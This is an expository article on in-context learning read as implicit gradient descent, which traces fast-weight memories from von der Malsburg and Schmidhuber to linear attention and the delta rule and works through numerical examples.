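# In-context learning as implicit gradient descent, and attention as a fast-weight memory

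## Attention, trained weights and learning from a prompt

In-context learning happens when a model improves at a task because of examples or other material in its prompt, while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. For example, a language model that has just read three English words with their French equivalents is more likely to give the French for a fourth, but the gain disappears when the prompt is removed. The effect is best known from transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

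One family of explanations treats learning from a prompt as learning in a fairly literal sense. According to these explanations, attention (the part of a transformer that carries information from one word to another) builds a temporary weight matrix from the prompt. This matrix serves as a short-term memory, and its entries are called fast weights. The change to the matrix would amount to gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. Parts of the idea go back to the 1980s, long before transformers. Researchers still dispute how far it holds for the language models that people use. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) calls the mechanism of in-context learning a central question and names gradient descent and Bayesian inference as proposed answers.

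### One layer of a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers stored for that token in the vocabulary. In GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, the vector has 12,288 entries. The model then has one vector per position in the text, written $h_t$ for position $t$, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer consists of attention followed by a small feed-forward network.

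Attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it, starts by multiplying the vector at each position by three trained matrices:

$$q_t = W_Q h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K h_t, \qquad v_t = W_V h_t$$

The results are the query, the key and the value, and the names come from looking things up in a memory. The key is the address to which a position writes, the value is the content that it writes there, and the query is the address from which a position reads. An ordinary computer memory returns the content of exactly one address, whereas attention returns a blend. The model takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), which is large when the vectors point in similar directions. It divides these scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, to stop them from growing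 with the size of the vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by these shares:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(k_j^\top q_t/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i \le t}\exp(k_i^\top q_t/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 20, 10 and 0 give almost all the weight to the first position, so softmax can retrieve a single memory with almost nothing from the others mixed in. The sums run only over positions up to $t$ because the model must predict the next token without access to it.

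A layer runs several such operations side by side, each with its own matrices, and each of them is a head. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that one can treat the heads as independent: each multiplies its output by a matrix $W_O$ of its own, and the layer adds up the results. The sum does not replace the old vector $h_t$. The layer adds it on top:

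$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O\, o_t$$

This addition is the residual connection. Because of it, whatever one layer has written remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The feed-forward network, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), follows the same pattern:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} h_t)$$

Here $g$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Modern models also rescale the vectors before each of the two parts (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*), but most theoretical work on in-context learning leaves this step out. After the last layer, one more trained matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

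The MLP processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Anything a model picks up from examples early in a prompt must therefore pass through attention to reach the position where the answer begins. This is the main reason explanations of in-context learning focus on attention.

Attention also gives the model a memory that grows with the text. Each position needs the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software running the model computes them once and keeps them in the KV cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates the cache's size for Llama-3-70B, whose trained weights take up 140 GB. Each token adds 327,680 bytes, so a text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB and a million tokens need 328 GB, more than twice the size of the weights. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, while *MosaicKV* (2026) puts the limit of frontier models at a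 million.

A transformer in use thus holds information in two places. The slow weights, which are the parameters set during training, stay the same for every prompt. The keys and values are computed from the current text and last only as long as that text is in context.

### Examples in the prompt

A prompt that contains a few worked examples and then an unfinished one is a few-shot prompt. With word pairs from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a study of how context sways language models, it can look like this:

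> otter ⇒ loutre, bread ⇒ pain, cheese ⇒ fromage, cat ⇒

A capable model continues with "chat" because of the three pairs. The prompt mentions neither French nor translation, and "cat ⇒" on its own could have many continuations.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made the effect widely known. Until then, researchers usually adapted a model to a language task by fine-tuning it, which means training the slow weights further by explicit gradient descent, typically on thousands of examples or more. Brown and colleagues kept all 175 billion of GPT-3's parameters fixed and varied only the prompt, which contained an instruction and either no examples, one example, or as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2%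 with many. The last figure was higher than that of earlier fine-tuned models that answered without consulting documents. Larger models also tended to benefit more from examples. The benefit was not universal, however, and on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did little better than chance even with many examples.

Brown and colleagues did not explain the effect, as they acknowledged in their discussion of limitations. They could not tell whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from training, and they suspected that the answer varies by task. The ability to translate must come from training, since nobody could work out "chat" from "loutre" and "fromage". The examples in the prompt above can at most indicate which task to perform. Unscrambling the letters of a word, or using an invented word after reading its definition, looks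 more like learning on the spot. They called understanding how few-shot learning works in detail "an important unexplored direction for future research".

In-context learning existed before it had that name. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, cite a network from 2001, not a transformer, that Hochreiter and colleagues trained to fit a new function from examples in its input. They also find it unsurprising that language models can do something similar. During training, a language model receives the correct token right after each prediction, so it will predict the rest of a document better if it uses this feedback. Training would then be an outer loop of learning that produces an inner one, which is known as metalearning, and Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3 in the same terms. This is a plausible account of why in-context learning arises, but it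 does not explain what the model computes when it uses the examples. The gradient-descent explanation is an attempt to do so.

### Gradient descent on a squared error

The simplest setting in which to make the explanation precise is linear regression. There are $N$ examples, each with an input vector $x_i$ and a target vector $y_i$, and a linear model predicts $W x_i$, where $W$ is a matrix. Learning means finding a $W$ that makes the predictions close to the targets. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, measure the distance by the squared error:

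$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

The gradient of $L$ is the direction in which a small change of $W$ raises the error fastest. Gradient descent moves $W$ the opposite way, by an amount that depends on a number $\eta$, the learning rate. One step changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = -\eta \nabla L(W) = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W x_i)\, x_i^\top$$

The difference $e_i = y_i - W x_i$ is the error on example $i$, and each term $e_i x_i^\top$ is an outer product, the matrix formed by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. If the error is $(3, -1)$ and the input is $(1, 2)$, the outer product has the rows $(3, 6)$ and $(-1, -2)$. The step is therefore a sum of these outer products, one for each example. Each entry of $W$ connects one entry of the input to one entry of the output, and its correction is large when both that input entry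 and the error in that output entry are large.

Suppose there are two examples, the input $(1, 0)$ with target 2 and the input $(0, 1)$ with target 3. Gradient descent starts from $W = (0, 0)$ with a learning rate of 1. The errors are 2 and 3, so the first step adds half of $(2, 0) + (0, 3)$ and gives $W = (1, 1.5)$. The squared error $L$ falls from 3.25 to about 0.81. For the new input $(1, 1)$, a perfect fit would predict 5. The prediction rises from 0 to 2.5 after the first step and to 3.75 after the second.

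The same prediction can come about in another way. Write $W_0$ for the matrix before the step and $x_*$ for a new input. Then

$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x_* = W_0 x_* + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\,(x_i^\top x_*)$$

The right-hand side can be evaluated without computing the updated matrix. We keep the inputs and errors, take the dot product of the new input with each stored input, and sum the errors, weighted by these dot products. In the example both dot products are 1, and half of $2 + 3$ is again 2.5.

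This is very close to attention, with inputs as keys, errors as values and the new input as the query. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) state in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* that any linear layer trained by gradient descent gives exactly the same outputs as its initial weights plus attention over every input and error signal from its training. They trace the mathematics to 1960s work on the perceptron, an early neural network. The match is exact only for a form of linear attention, which omits the softmax. The dot products in the regression formula can be negative and need not sum to one, whereas softmax shares are always positive and sum to one.

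Subscripted matrices such as $W_K$ and $W_V$ are part of the slow weights, while $W$ without a subscript is a matrix that changes with the examples.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $h_t$ | vector at position $t$ inside the transformer |
| $k, v, q$ | key, value and query |
| $W_K, W_V, W_Q, W_O$ | trained matrices of an attention head (slow weights) |
| $W$ | matrix fitted to the examples, or written from the context (fast weights) |
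| $W_0$, $\Delta W$ | starting point of $W$, and the change to it |
| $x_i, y_i$ | input and target of example $i$, out of $N$ |
| $x_*$ | new input, for which the model must predict the target |
| $e_i$ | error on example $i$, $y_i - W x_i$ |
| $L$, $\eta$ | squared error, and learning rate |
| $v k^\top$ | outer product of a value and a key |

### The puzzle and three answers of different strength

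During in-context learning the parameters stay frozen, and only the hidden states (the vectors $h_t$) change as the model processes the prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states in its definition. Yet the model behaves as if it had learned something. The puzzle is why the prompt often changes the output in the direction that training would have changed it, so that more examples of a task lead to better answers on new cases. A change in output alone would not be puzzling, since any function can give different outputs for different inputs.

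The regression formula shows that a system can store examples, compare new inputs with them, and give the same answers as a system whose weights have changed. In implicit gradient descent, a forward pass (one run of the input through the network) gives the same output as a model updated by gradient steps on the context, although no external optimiser performs the update. The inner loss is the error function that these steps would reduce.

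Whether transformers really work this way is a further matter, and the literature contains three separate claims about it:

- **Transformers can implement gradient descent:** some setting of the slow weights makes the forward pass compute gradient steps on the examples in the prompt.
- **Small trained transformers do implement it:** when researchers train small transformers on sets of worked examples, training arrives at such a setting or at something that behaves very much like it.
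- **Pretrained language models do implement it:** models trained to predict ordinary text, such as GPT-3, process a few-shot prompt by implicit gradient descent.

Von Oswald and colleagues argue, under separate headings, that transformers can implement gradient descent and that small trained transformers do. They offer the claim that language models also learn in context this way as a hypothesis. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) states that claim as fact in its subtitle, while *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) treats it as an open question.

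A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves raise this objection against a more complicated construction, which Akyürek and colleagues developed in parallel with theirs. Generalizing from small models to language models requires an even larger inference. In the basic experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, each token contains an input and its target side by side, and the attention has no softmax. A language model receives "otter", the arrow and "loutre" one after another, in a sequence that nobody has sorted into inputs and targets, and its attention normally uses softmax.

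## Fast weights before the transformer, 1981–2016

A typical neural network of the 1980s kept information in two places. The weights on its connections changed slowly during training and held its general knowledge. The activations of its units (the numbers its artificial neurons currently output) held everything about the current input. Researchers working on fast weights wanted to add a third place, in connections that change quickly enough to store what the network has just seen. One attraction was capacity, since a network of 100 units has only 100 activations but up to 10,000 connections.

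### Temporary bindings

The idea first arose from a problem in brain theory. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, blue, square and circle. A red square next to a blue circle activates all four units, and so does a blue square next to a red circle. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) argued more generally that the activity of cells cannot show how they are related, for example that they represent parts of the same object. As a remedy, von der Malsburg proposed synaptic modulation, in which synapses (the connections between nerve cells) switch quickly between a conducting and a non-conducting state, depending on correlations between signals. Von der Malsburg regarded this switching as the basis of short-term memory, and slower plasticity as that of long-term memory. Shutting off connections that are useless at the moment should also reduce interference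 between memories.

Feldman proposed something similar in 1982 under the name "dynamic connections". Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, credit the two with showing that fast-changing weights can bind several properties into a coherent whole, or find an approximate match between two structured domains. Hinton and Plaut also list other uses, such as storing a new association after a single presentation, or saving the state of an unfinished procedure so that the same units can run another in the meantime.

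### Two weights on each connection

Hinton and Plaut studied a different use, the recovery of old memories. In their network, each connection has a slow weight and a fast weight, and its effective strength is their sum. (Von der Malsburg's proposal multiplies them instead, as Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) explain in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*.) Both weights follow the same gradient, which backpropagation computes from the error at the output. Their learning rates differ, and the fast weight also decays towards zero by 1% after every update.

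The network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. Hinton and Plaut first trained it on 100 associations between random 10-bit inputs and random 10-bit outputs. After 1,300 passes, it had learned them perfectly. By then the errors were so small that decay had reduced the fast weights almost to zero, and the slow weights stored the associations. Hinton and Plaut then trained the network on 5 new associations for 400 passes without rehearsing the old ones, which damaged the old memories. Finally, they retrained it on some of the original 100. In the early passes, the associations they had left out improved almost as much as the retrained ones, even when they retrained only 10 of the 100.

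The result is surprising because the associations were random, so that knowing one gives no clue to another. The explanation is that every association is spread over many connections, and retraining on a few pushes all of these connections back towards their old values. For a simpler network without hidden units, Hinton and Plaut calculated the size of the effect. Retraining on one association gives another, on average, a quarter of the improvement that it would get from direct retraining. If 50 of 100 associations take part, each of the others receives 50 quarters, while each of the 50 receives its own full share and 49 quarters. The ratio is

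$$\frac{50 \times 0.25}{1 + 49 \times 0.25} \approx 0.94$$

With 10 retrained associations, the same formula gives about 0.77. These figures apply only to the start of retraining, and the transfer shrinks as retraining goes on.

Hinton and Plaut point out that the effect does not depend on fast weights, since retraining the slow weights would produce it too. The advantage of fast weights is that the recovery is temporary, so the 5 newer associations return undamaged once the fast weights decay. The experiment is also an early case of gradient descent on a few examples temporarily changing a network's weights. But the gradient descent is explicit, because an external training procedure supplies the correct outputs and computes every update, and the network does not control what its fast weights store.

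### Outer products as a memory

A simpler way to write into weights was already available. In the 1970s and early 1980s, Kohonen, Hopfield and others studied associative memories, which keep no copies of patterns but reconstruct them from a weight matrix that all the patterns share. To store a value $v$ under a key $k$, such a memory adds the outer product $v k^\top$ to the matrix. To read, it multiplies the matrix by a key. With two stored pairs,

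$$(v_1 k_1^\top + v_2 k_2^\top)\,k_1 = v_1\,(k_1^\top k_1) + v_2\,(k_2^\top k_1)$$

If the keys have length one and are at right angles, the second term is zero and the memory returns exactly $v_1$. If they are not at right angles, the result also includes a multiple of $v_2$. For example, if the memory stores 5 under $(1, 0)$ and 7 under $(0.6, 0.8)$, reading with the first key returns $5 + 7 \times 0.6 = 9.2$.

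According to *Perspectives in Memory Research*, a 1988 review, one attraction of the earliest such models is that each synapse can compute its strength in a single trial from information available at that synapse. But learning this way limits how much the models can store. A Hopfield network, which stores each pattern as its own key and so can complete a pattern from part of it, holds only about 0.15 binary patterns per unit, or 150 patterns for 1,000 units. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) gives this figure and adds that repeated error correction would use the same weights much more efficiently.

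Outer products also connect these memories to gradient descent. For linear regression, a gradient step adds a sum of outer products of errors and inputs to $W$. When $W$ starts at zero, the errors equal the targets, so one step gives the same matrix, up to a constant factor, as a memory that stores each target under its input. A second step uses only the remaining errors, whereas the memory would store the full targets again.

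According to Schlag and colleagues, the older memories did not learn what to store. Their designers fixed the storage rule in advance and applied it to given patterns.

### A slow network that writes the fast weights

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, used a second network to select the patterns. The system processes a sequence of inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ with two feedforward networks. The slow network has ordinary trained weights, and its outputs specify changes to the fast network's weights. The fast network produces the answers, and its weights are the system's short-term memory.

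Schmidhuber gives two forms for the instructions. In the first, the slow network has one output for every fast weight, which becomes expensive: a fast network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs would require 10,000 of them. In the second, the slow network has one output for each unit where a fast connection starts and one for each unit where a fast connection ends, 200 in all. These outputs form two vectors, which later authors call the key $k_t$ and the value $v_t$, and their outer product gives the change of every fast weight at once. If the fast network is a single matrix $W_t$ (the subscript marks the time step), one step of the system is

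$$y_t = W_{t-1}\,x_t, \qquad W_t = \sigma\!\left(W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top\right)$$

The fast network first computes its output with the weights from the previous step. The slow network then computes $k_t$ and $v_t$ from the current input, and the system adds their outer product to the matrix. The function $\sigma$ squashes every entry to between 0 and 1. Schlag and colleagues, who showed that the core of this scheme reappears in linear attention, put the update before the output, so that the weight change from the current input can affect the output at the same step.

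Training changes only the slow network. If the answer $y_t$ is wrong, the gradient of the error passes through the fast weights to the earlier instructions that produced them, and from there to the slow weights. The slow network can thus learn to store information that the fast network will use many steps later. This works because every operation in the chain is differentiable, but the basic version of the algorithm takes a lot of memory. It tracks how each fast weight depends on each slow weight, so 10,000 of each would require storing 100 million extra numbers.

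Klaus Bergner, a student in Munich, tested the system on two small tasks. In the first, the input is an endless stream of the events A, B and C, and the output must switch on only when a B arrives for the first time since the last A. Any amount of time can pass between the A and the B. The system succeeded once its error had stayed within 0.05 for 100 steps in a row. This took at most 300 time steps with one output per fast weight, and at most 800 with the outer product. The squashing function helps explain how the system could bridge long gaps, because with Bergner's settings a fast weight near 0 or 1 stays there until a new instruction moves it. A single weight can therefore store one bit. Schmidhuber's journal article *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) describes this as a potential advantage over recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves and use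 whole units to do the same.

The second task was a binding problem. A driver parks in one of three slots and must later recall which one. The slow network receives the slot as input for one time step, along with three inputs that switch on and off at random. The fast network has a single input unit, named WHERE-IS-MY-CAR?, and one output unit for each slot. Within 6,000 time steps the slow network learned to create a strong temporary connection from the input unit to the output unit for the right slot. Bergner ran this task only with the direct method, which uses one slow-network output per fast weight, so only the first task tests the outer-product version. The fast network in that task has three connections, so the direct method needs three outputs, while the outer product needs four. These experiments show that gradient descent can train such a system, but they did not test it at scale.

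Schmidhuber notes that in 1990 Möller and Thrun had already published essentially the same equation for one network to change another's weights. He says his own work differed in its exact gradient-descent algorithm for sequences. Schlag and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, also say that the first network to learn by gradient descent how to compute quick changes to fast weights appeared in 1991. The form of the update is still fixed by hand, as it was in the associative memories, but training determines the contents of the two vectors, and hence what the system stores, where, and when.

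Training could in principle lead the slow network to store errors as values with inputs as keys, which would make the fast weights follow gradient descent. Nothing in the design requires this, and the slow network would also need to receive the targets or errors as input. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a related design by Schmidhuber from 1992, in which a single recurrent network serves as both the slow and the fast network, receives its own errors as input, and can read and modify each of its own weights.

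Schmidhuber's *Reducing the ratio between learning complexity and number of time-varying variables* (1993) introduced a recurrent version of the two-network system. A recurrent network with $H$ hidden units normally carries $H$ changing numbers from one step to the next, and outer-product updates raise this to the order of $H^2$. The article also discusses how a network could learn what Schmidhuber calls "internal spotlights of attention". The retrospective dates outer-product updates to this article, although the 1991 paper already contains them as the second form of instruction.

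### Attention to the recent past

Ba and colleagues returned to fast weights in 2016, when recurrent networks were still the usual choice for text and speech. They added a fast matrix $W_t$ to such a network and wrote the hidden vector $h_t$ (the activations of the hidden units) into it at every step:

$$W_t = \lambda W_{t-1} + \eta\, h_t h_t^\top$$

The decay rate $\lambda$ determines how fast old memories fade. At 0.9, a memory retains about 35% of its strength after ten steps. The write rate $\eta$, for which they used 0.5, determines how strongly each new state enters. The hidden vector is both key and value, as in a Hopfield network. The model writes to memory at every step, so it doesn't have to learn when or where to write. The slow weights influence the memory only through the hidden states that go into it.

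Reading takes place in an inner loop. The network first computes a provisional hidden state from the current input and the previous state. It multiplies this provisional state by the fast matrix, adds the result to the same two contributions as before, and obtains a revised state, which it can put through the loop again. Ba and colleagues show what one pass contributes. If $h$ is the provisional state and the matrix started at zero,

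$$W_t\,h = \eta \sum_{\tau \le t} \lambda^{t-\tau}\, h_\tau\,(h_\tau^\top h)$$

This is a sum of past hidden states, each weighted by its similarity to the current one and by its age. It amounts to attention without a softmax. A past state that resembles the current state pulls the current state closer to it, and so receives more weight on the next pass. The formula also made the experiments practical, because storing past states and comparing them was more efficient on a computer than maintaining a separate matrix for every sequence. However, one of the aims had been to avoid storing such copies, since a brain presumably has to work without them.

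The main test was a retrieval task. The network reads a string such as "c9k8j3f1??c", in which digits follow letters, and must answer with the digit that followed the last letter on its first appearance, here 9. Each hidden state depends partly on the one before it, so the state after "9" can carry a trace of "c", and a second "c" can then call it up. Ba and colleagues trained on 100,000 strings and tested on 20,000. They compared the fast-weight network with a plain recurrent network (IRNN), with an LSTM, whose gates control what its memory cells keep, and with an LSTM that has an associative memory of its own. The error rates depended heavily on the number of hidden units:

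| Network | 20 units | 50 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRNN | 62.11% | 60.23% | 0.34% |
| LSTM | 60.81% | 1.85% | 0% |
| Associative LSTM | 60.13% | 1.62% | 0% |
| Fast weights | 1.81% | 0% | 0% |

The advantage is large at 20 units and almost gone at 100. This fits the claim that fast weights provide extra memory, since a fast-weight network with 20 units also has a fast matrix of 400 entries. Networks with equal numbers of units therefore did not have equal memory. Ba and colleagues call this a toy task to which their method is very well suited. The evidence for the inner loop is weaker, because extra passes gave similar results on this task.

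The gains were smaller on less tailored problems. When the networks had to recognise handwritten digits from a series of 24 small patches, the LSTM had an error rate of 12% with 50 features and 1.10% with 200, while the fast-weight network had 7.21% and 0.85%. In recognising facial expressions, the fast-weight network reached 86.34% accuracy and the LSTM 81.32%, but a convolutional network, the standard design for images, reached 88.23%.

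### The comparison with synapses

Irie and Gershman interpret the fast matrix as a set of synapses that hold short-term memory in their changing strengths. They suggest that fast-weight programmers and models of synaptic plasticity point to a convergence of natural and artificial intelligence. Timescales lend the biological interpretation some support. Ba and colleagues argue that working memory, which lasts from about 100 milliseconds to minutes, is too slow for activations that fade within some 10 milliseconds and too fast for long-term changes in synapses. Short-term changes in synapses operate between these timescales: leftover calcium in the sending cell temporarily strengthens a synapse, and depletion of neurotransmitter weakens it. However, both mechanisms act on the sending side, whereas an outer product depends on activity at both ends of a connection. Plasticity that depends on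 the relative timing of both cells' signals would be a closer match, and Ba and colleagues mention that it can also operate at this speed. Still, synapses that change at the right speed are not evidence that brains store values under keys, or that one group of neurons learns to program the synapses of another.

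## Linear attention recognised as a fast-weight memory, 2020–2022

A standard transformer compares each new token's query with every earlier key, so the computation for a whole text grows with the square of its length. In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) removed this quadratic growth by changing the formula for attention. Their aim was speed, but their formula was nearly the one that Schmidhuber had used in 1991 to let one network write the weights of another. A year later, Schlag and colleagues pointed out the similarity and used it to explain and partly fix a weakness of the faster models.

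### From a list of tokens to one matrix

In standard attention, the softmax needs all the scores of a query at once, so the model has to keep every key. Without the softmax (and the scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$), each value simply counts in proportion to its score, and the products can be regrouped:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} v_j\,(k_j^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{j \le t} v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q_t = W_t\, q_t$$

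The only rule used here is that matrix multiplication is associative: multiplying $v_j$ by the number $k_j^\top q_t$ gives the same vector as multiplying the outer product $v_j k_j^\top$ by $q_t$. The bracket no longer contains the query. The model can therefore add up the outer products as it reads, starting from $W_0 = 0$:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

Suppose the context stores the value 5 under the key $(1, 0)$ and the value 2 under $(0, 1)$, and the query is $(1, 1)$. Attention without softmax computes two scores of 1 and returns $5 + 2 = 7$. The fast-weight matrix is $W = (5, 2)$, and multiplying it by the query also gives 7.

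This is a fast-weight programmer, with the trained matrices $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_Q$ as the slow network and $W_t$ as the fast one. Unlike the 1991 system, attention without softmax does not squash the fast weights, and it reads them with a separate query instead of the raw input.

The matrix also saves space. If keys and values have 64 entries each, storing a token takes 128 numbers, while the matrix takes 4,096 in total, so the matrix is smaller from the 33rd token on and never grows. Irie and Gershman remark that the equivalence may seem puzzling, since one memory grows without limit and the other has a fixed size. They explain that a growing memory is useful only because of the softmax. Without a way to pick out single entries sharply, a list of a million keys and values can do no more than the matrix that sums them.

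The identity is exact for a model without softmax. Removing the softmax from a trained language model would change its outputs, and the derivation does not bound the size of that change.

### Feature maps and normalisation

Katharopoulos and colleagues did not drop the softmax outright. They started from a general form of attention, in which the share of each token is its similarity to the query divided by the sum of all similarities. Softmax attention uses the exponential of the dot product as its similarity. They replaced it with $\phi(k)^\top \phi(q)$, where the feature map $\phi$ turns a key or query into another vector with positive entries. The same regrouping then works, with one extra running sum for the denominator:

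$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t), \qquad o_t = \frac{W_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t^\top \phi(q_t)}$$

Since the features are positive, the shares are positive and sum to one, as in softmax attention. Katharopoulos and colleagues chose a $\phi$ that maps each entry $x$ to $x + 1$ if $x$ is positive and to $e^x$ otherwise. They reported performance similar to that of ordinary transformers on image generation and speech recognition, and generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences. Irie and Gershman, however, write that this model largely lags behind softmax transformers in practice. They also note that later models of this type omit the denominator.

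### How many associations fit

As in older associative memories, a linear transformer can retrieve values without interference only if their keys are orthogonal, and $d$ dimensions allow at most $d$ such keys. Schlag and colleagues conclude that a linear transformer may exceed its capacity as soon as the text has more tokens than the keys have dimensions.

A feature map can raise the limit, which depends on the number of entries in $\phi(k)$. Schlag and colleagues proposed a map called DPFP that sets negative numbers to zero and then multiplies pairs of entries. In the simplest case, it turns a key with two entries into four features, one for each combination of signs, and only the feature for the key's own combination can be nonzero. Two keys from different quadrants of the plane therefore become orthogonal. FAVOR+, the feature map from the Performer model, instead uses random features to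 approximate the softmax, and the approximation improves as the number of features grows.

To test the limit, Schlag and colleagues trained models to read a list of key-value pairs, each with a different key, and then return the value for one of the keys. The keys had 64 entries. With the map of Katharopoulos and colleagues, which keeps that size, errors began to accumulate at about 60 pairs. Three versions of DPFP, with 128, 256 and 384 features, started to fail as the number of pairs approached the number of features. FAVOR+ never reached zero error. Softmax attention did best, although it too had trouble converging fully with more than 500 pairs.

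The limit of $d$ applies to exact retrieval. A memory can hold more if the right value only has to score higher than all the wrong ones. For this criterion, with random keys and values, *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a limit of

$$\frac{p \log p}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

where $p$ is the number of associations. With $d = 64$ this gives about 350, though the formula is strictly valid only for large $d$. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) adds that when the number of associations grows in proportion to $d^2$, no matrix can rank every right answer first. Both results concern the best possible matrix for a given set of pairs. Adding up outer products in a single pass does not generally produce that matrix.

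### The delta rule

Even within its capacity, a memory that only adds cannot correct itself. Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced the additive update with the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff had introduced in 1960 for training simple networks. The model first reads what the memory currently returns for the new key, and then writes only the difference between this and the new value:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

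The write strength $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1. The slow weights compute it from the current token, so training can teach the model to overwrite at some tokens and to leave the memory almost unchanged at others. (With a feature map, $\phi(k_t)$ takes the place of $k_t$.)

This update is one step of gradient descent. Take as the inner loss the squared error that the memory makes on the current pair:

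$$L_t(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W k_t - v_t \rVert^2, \qquad \nabla L_t(W) = (W k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

A step from $W_{t-1}$ against the gradient, with learning rate $\beta_t$, gives

$$W_{t-1} - \beta_t \nabla L_t(W_{t-1}) = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

which is the delta rule. For linear regression, the same formula would be gradient descent on one example at a time, with the key as input and the value as target.

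The memory from above, $W = (5, 2)$, shows the difference between the two rules. Suppose the context now changes the value of the key $(1, 0)$ from 5 to 3. The additive rule adds $3 \times (1, 0)$, so reading $(1, 0)$ returns 8, the sum of the old and new values. The delta rule with $\beta = 1$ reads 5 from the memory, computes an error of $3 - 5 = -2$, and adds $-2 \times (1, 0)$. Reading $(1, 0)$ now returns 3, and $(0, 1)$ still returns 2.

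Next, the context assigns 5 to a third key, $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with the first two. Under the delta rule, the memory returns $3 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 = 3.4$ for this key. The error is $5 - 3.4 = 1.6$, so the update adds $1.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, 1.28)$.

| After writing | $W$, additive rule | $W$, delta rule, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 at $(1, 0)$ | $(5, 0)$ | $(5, 0)$ |
| 2 at $(0, 1)$ | $(5, 2)$ | $(5, 2)$ |
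| 3 at $(1, 0)$ | $(8, 2)$ | $(3, 2)$ |
| 5 at $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $(11, 6)$ | $(3.96, 3.28)$ |

The third key now returns exactly 5, but reading $(1, 0)$ returns 3.96 instead of 3. The delta rule guarantees the correct value only for the last pair written. No rule could store all three pairs exactly here, because the first two already determine $W = (3, 2)$. When keys overlap but an exact solution exists, going through the pairs repeatedly would find it, but a model that reads its context once makes just one update per token.

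Schlag and colleagues compare their delta rule with a gate that Peng and colleagues proposed at about the same time. The gate multiplies the whole matrix by $1 - \beta$ before adding $\beta v k^\top$. With $\beta = 0.5$, writing 3 at $(1, 0)$ changes the stored value from 5 to 4 under both rules. But the gate also reduces the value at $(0, 1)$ from 2 to 1, while the delta rule does not change it.

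At $\beta = 1$, the update replaces the stored value exactly only if the key has length 1. If the key has length 2, the update changes the stored value by four times the error. Schlag and colleagues prevent this overshoot by dividing the positive features of each key by their sum, which keeps the length at 1 or below. Without this normalisation, their language models diverged.

Schlag and colleagues built in the gradient descent by choosing the update rule. Its loss measures how well the memory returns $v_t$ for $k_t$, which need not be the target and input of any task in the prompt. Irie and Gershman show that the additive rule also has an inner loss, $-v_t^\top W k_t$. This loss falls without limit as $W$ grows in the right direction, so the updates don't stop when the memory is correct, which is why the additive memory returned 8.

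### Results on retrieval, translation and Wikipedia text

Schlag and colleagues first tested overwriting on its own. They drew 40 pairs from 20 keys and 20 values, so a key could appear several times. The correct answer for each key was the value most recently paired with it. The additive rule failed, and the delta rule outperformed every alternative they tried. The ranking stayed the same in tests with up to 200 keys.

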